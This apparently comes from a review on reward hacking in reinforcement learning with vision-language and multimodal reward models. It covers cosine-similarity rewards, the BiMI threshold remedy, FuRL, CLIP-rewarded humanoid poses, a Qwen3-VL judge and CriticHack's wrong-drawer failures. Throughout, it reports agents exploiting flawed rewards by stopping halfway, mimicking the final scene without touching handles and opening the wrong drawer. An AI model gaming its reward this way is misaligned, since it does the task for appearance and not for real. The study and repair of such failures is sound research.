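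The problem is worse when the true reward is far away. In the Montezuma runs with the cosine reward, a reward lost 1% of its value for every step the agent had to wait. At that rate, a true reward of 1 that is 300 steps away is worth 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05 now, while a false reward of 0.1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.09. If the false reward is at the bottom of a cliff and the fall ends the run, the agent still scores higher by falling than by going for the true reward.

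A captioning model has no reason to prefer either of two captions with the same score. But an agent has a reason to stop halfway if a half-finished task scores as high as a finished one, because stopping takes fewer steps. A tie can therefore affect an agent in the same way as a score that wrongly favours the easier behaviour.

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. It treats the added reward as an estimate h(s) of V\*(s), the most reward that any policy could still collect from state s. The loss due to errors in this estimate is at most a constant times

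(sum of V\* − h along the best policy's path) + (sum of h − Ṽ\* along the agent's own path)

where Ṽ\* is the best possible value once the game includes the added reward, and later steps count for less. If h is suitably cautious, the second sum cannot be positive. A single overestimate can break this guarantee, and the agent then steers towards the overestimated states, which may make the sum grow. However, the argument compares upper limits rather than actual losses, and estimates that are much too low also increase the first sum.

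### A single reward above a threshold

The remedy in the same study, called BiMI, gives a reward only when the score is high enough, and only once per instruction. Huang and colleagues set the threshold q so that about 90% of correct recordings score above it. The reward is

r = max(1[score ≥ q] − p, 0)

where the bracket is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The number p is the share of steps in the previous round of play at which the score for this instruction was above q. An instruction that seemed fulfilled 40% of the time thus earns only 0.6.

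These are the results for the version that uses the latest frame:

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Cosine | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, agents trained with BiMI scored three times as high as those rewarded with cosine similarity, and in Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned very little for falling off cliffs. But combining BiMI with exploration was clearly better than exploration alone only in Montezuma. The results were about the same in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter, where subtracting p penalised actions agents must repeat to survive, such as drinking water.

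A threshold helps because it ignores the many middling scores and removes the advantage of lingering. It does not correct the order of the scores, so a failure that scores above q gets the same reward as a success. Thresholds can also help with other judges. The multimodal judge in *VLAW* (2026) accepted too many failed robot runs when asked for a plain yes or no, and far fewer when a "yes" needed a probability above 0.8.

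### A gripper that never touches the handle

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, found a similar problem with a simulated robot arm. They call cosine rewards "fuzzy" because the rewards capture the coarse meaning of a scene but miss details. Even when an expert demonstrated pressing a button, the cosine did not rise steadily as the arm got closer to finishing.

An arm trained with this reward to close a window moved to the window but never touched the handle. When the task was to open a door, the arm moved to where the gripper would be after opening it, again without touching the handle. The score depended on how the scene looked, and the arm could reproduce part of the final scene without closing the window or opening the door.

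The game's reward for success could not correct this because the arm never succeeded. Fu and colleagues therefore let a second agent, trained only on task success, take turns controlling the arm. Once either agent had succeeded, the researchers trained two small networks on top of the frozen encoders, using the same kind of loss as UMIC, so that frames from successful runs would score higher than frames from failed runs by a set margin. The method improved learning, but it needs a separate signal of success, which the cosine was supposed to replace.

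### A humanoid that learns to kneel

Plain CLIP similarity can also work well as the only reward. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to match single-sentence descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. Its success rate was 64% for hands on hips and 0% for crossed arms and for standing on one leg.

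For each pose, Rocamonde and colleagues evaluated the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward, so on five tasks a high reward coincided with success. One of the researchers judged the recordings, counting a run as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. The tasks suit CLIP because a pose such as kneeling is visible in a single frame and doesn't depend on the order of events or on a second object. The researchers suspect that crossed arms and hands on hips look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to tell them apart, and that the humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

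Encoder size made a large difference. For kneeling, the success rate was 0% with three smaller versions of CLIP and 100% with the largest, ViT-bigG-14. The agreement between the reward and human labels improved gradually with size, so the success rate jumped once the reward became good enough to learn from. A larger encoder may not fix every weakness, since ViT-bigG-14 was hardly better than ViT-B/32 on SugarCrepe at detecting that two objects had changed places.

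More realistic frames also improved success rates. With the simulator's original colours, the agent trained to kneel succeeded in 36% of runs. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. CLIP was trained mostly on web pictures, so when an agent fails in a game with crude graphics, the cause may be the unfamiliar frames rather than CLIP's handling of grammar. Tests that use captions of ordinary photographs don't have the problem of unfamiliar images.

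Rocamonde and colleagues also tested a way to ignore irrelevant parts of the frame. With **s** for the frame's vector and **g** for the instruction's, the reward becomes

1 − ½ ‖α proj(**s**) + (1 − α)**s** − **g**‖²

where proj(**s**) is the closest point to **s** on the line between the instruction and a neutral description, "a humanoid robot". Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary cosine, which they used for the eight poses. Higher values brought the reward closer to human labels for kneeling, especially with small encoders.

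### Replacing the cosine with a multimodal judge

A multimodal judge can assess from several frames whether a robot has finished its task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge to train a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The judge's reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

The judge's errors on demonstrations help to explain this. It accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished, but only 0.6% of those in which it was finished. Unfinished work was therefore more likely to earn a reward than finished work, and training could make the rewarded mistakes more common. This is reward hacking, even though the reward doesn't use cosine similarity. In one test with two tasks, a judge with four times as many parameters brought no substantial improvement.

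Gumbsch and colleagues kept the judge and changed its instruction. A second model proposed new wordings, and the program kept those that reduced errors on three demonstrations, giving far more weight to false successes than to missed successes. For placing a can in a container, false successes fell from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of real successes the judge detected also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same demonstrations used to choose the wording, but agents trained with the new instructions also did better, including on a real robot. One of the chosen instructions describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the judge identified it as red.

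Even models built for robotics can make such errors. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a run that ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged, but only two out of five to a run that opened a drawer as requested.

### The right action on the wrong object

Training can raise an agent's success rate while also making a particular error more common. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers, using a multimodal reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the arm failed the task and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the simulator rewarded progress on the correct drawer instead, success rose by 13.9 points and this error by only 1.6. On a real robot, the policies trained with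 Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before training.

Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. Before training, its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all runs. Most failures achieved little and scored low, so opening any drawer was an improvement. For training with a KL penalty of strength β, Luo and colleagues express this as

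d log p(c) / d(1/β) = mean reward of outcome c − mean reward of all runs

where p(c) is how often outcome c occurs. The equation holds when the penalty is strong and the policy has moved little. An error can therefore become more common even if it scores slightly below a success, as long as it scores above the runs it replaces. The same reasoning applies to a score that cannot tell a red cube from a blue one. Training on it may teach the agent to stack cubes and, along with that, to stack the wrong one.

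Wrong-object failures also rose in 11 of 20 smaller runs. The reward in each run was either Robometer or LIV, a contrastive score made for robots that measures the cosine similarity between image and text. The 11 included runs with each reward.

The rule can identify a risky reward before training starts because it needs only runs from the untrained policy. Someone labels the outcomes of those runs, and the reward is risky if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they could replace. The prediction was right in all nine main studies, including seven in which Luo and colleagues made it before training.

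One repair changes the frames given to the reward model, Robometer. After each run, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its original place and redraws the frames, so opening the wrong drawer looks the same as doing nothing. In one stacking task, training on the ordinary reward raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. Training on the redrawn frames reduced them to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. The repair needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can move the objects back.
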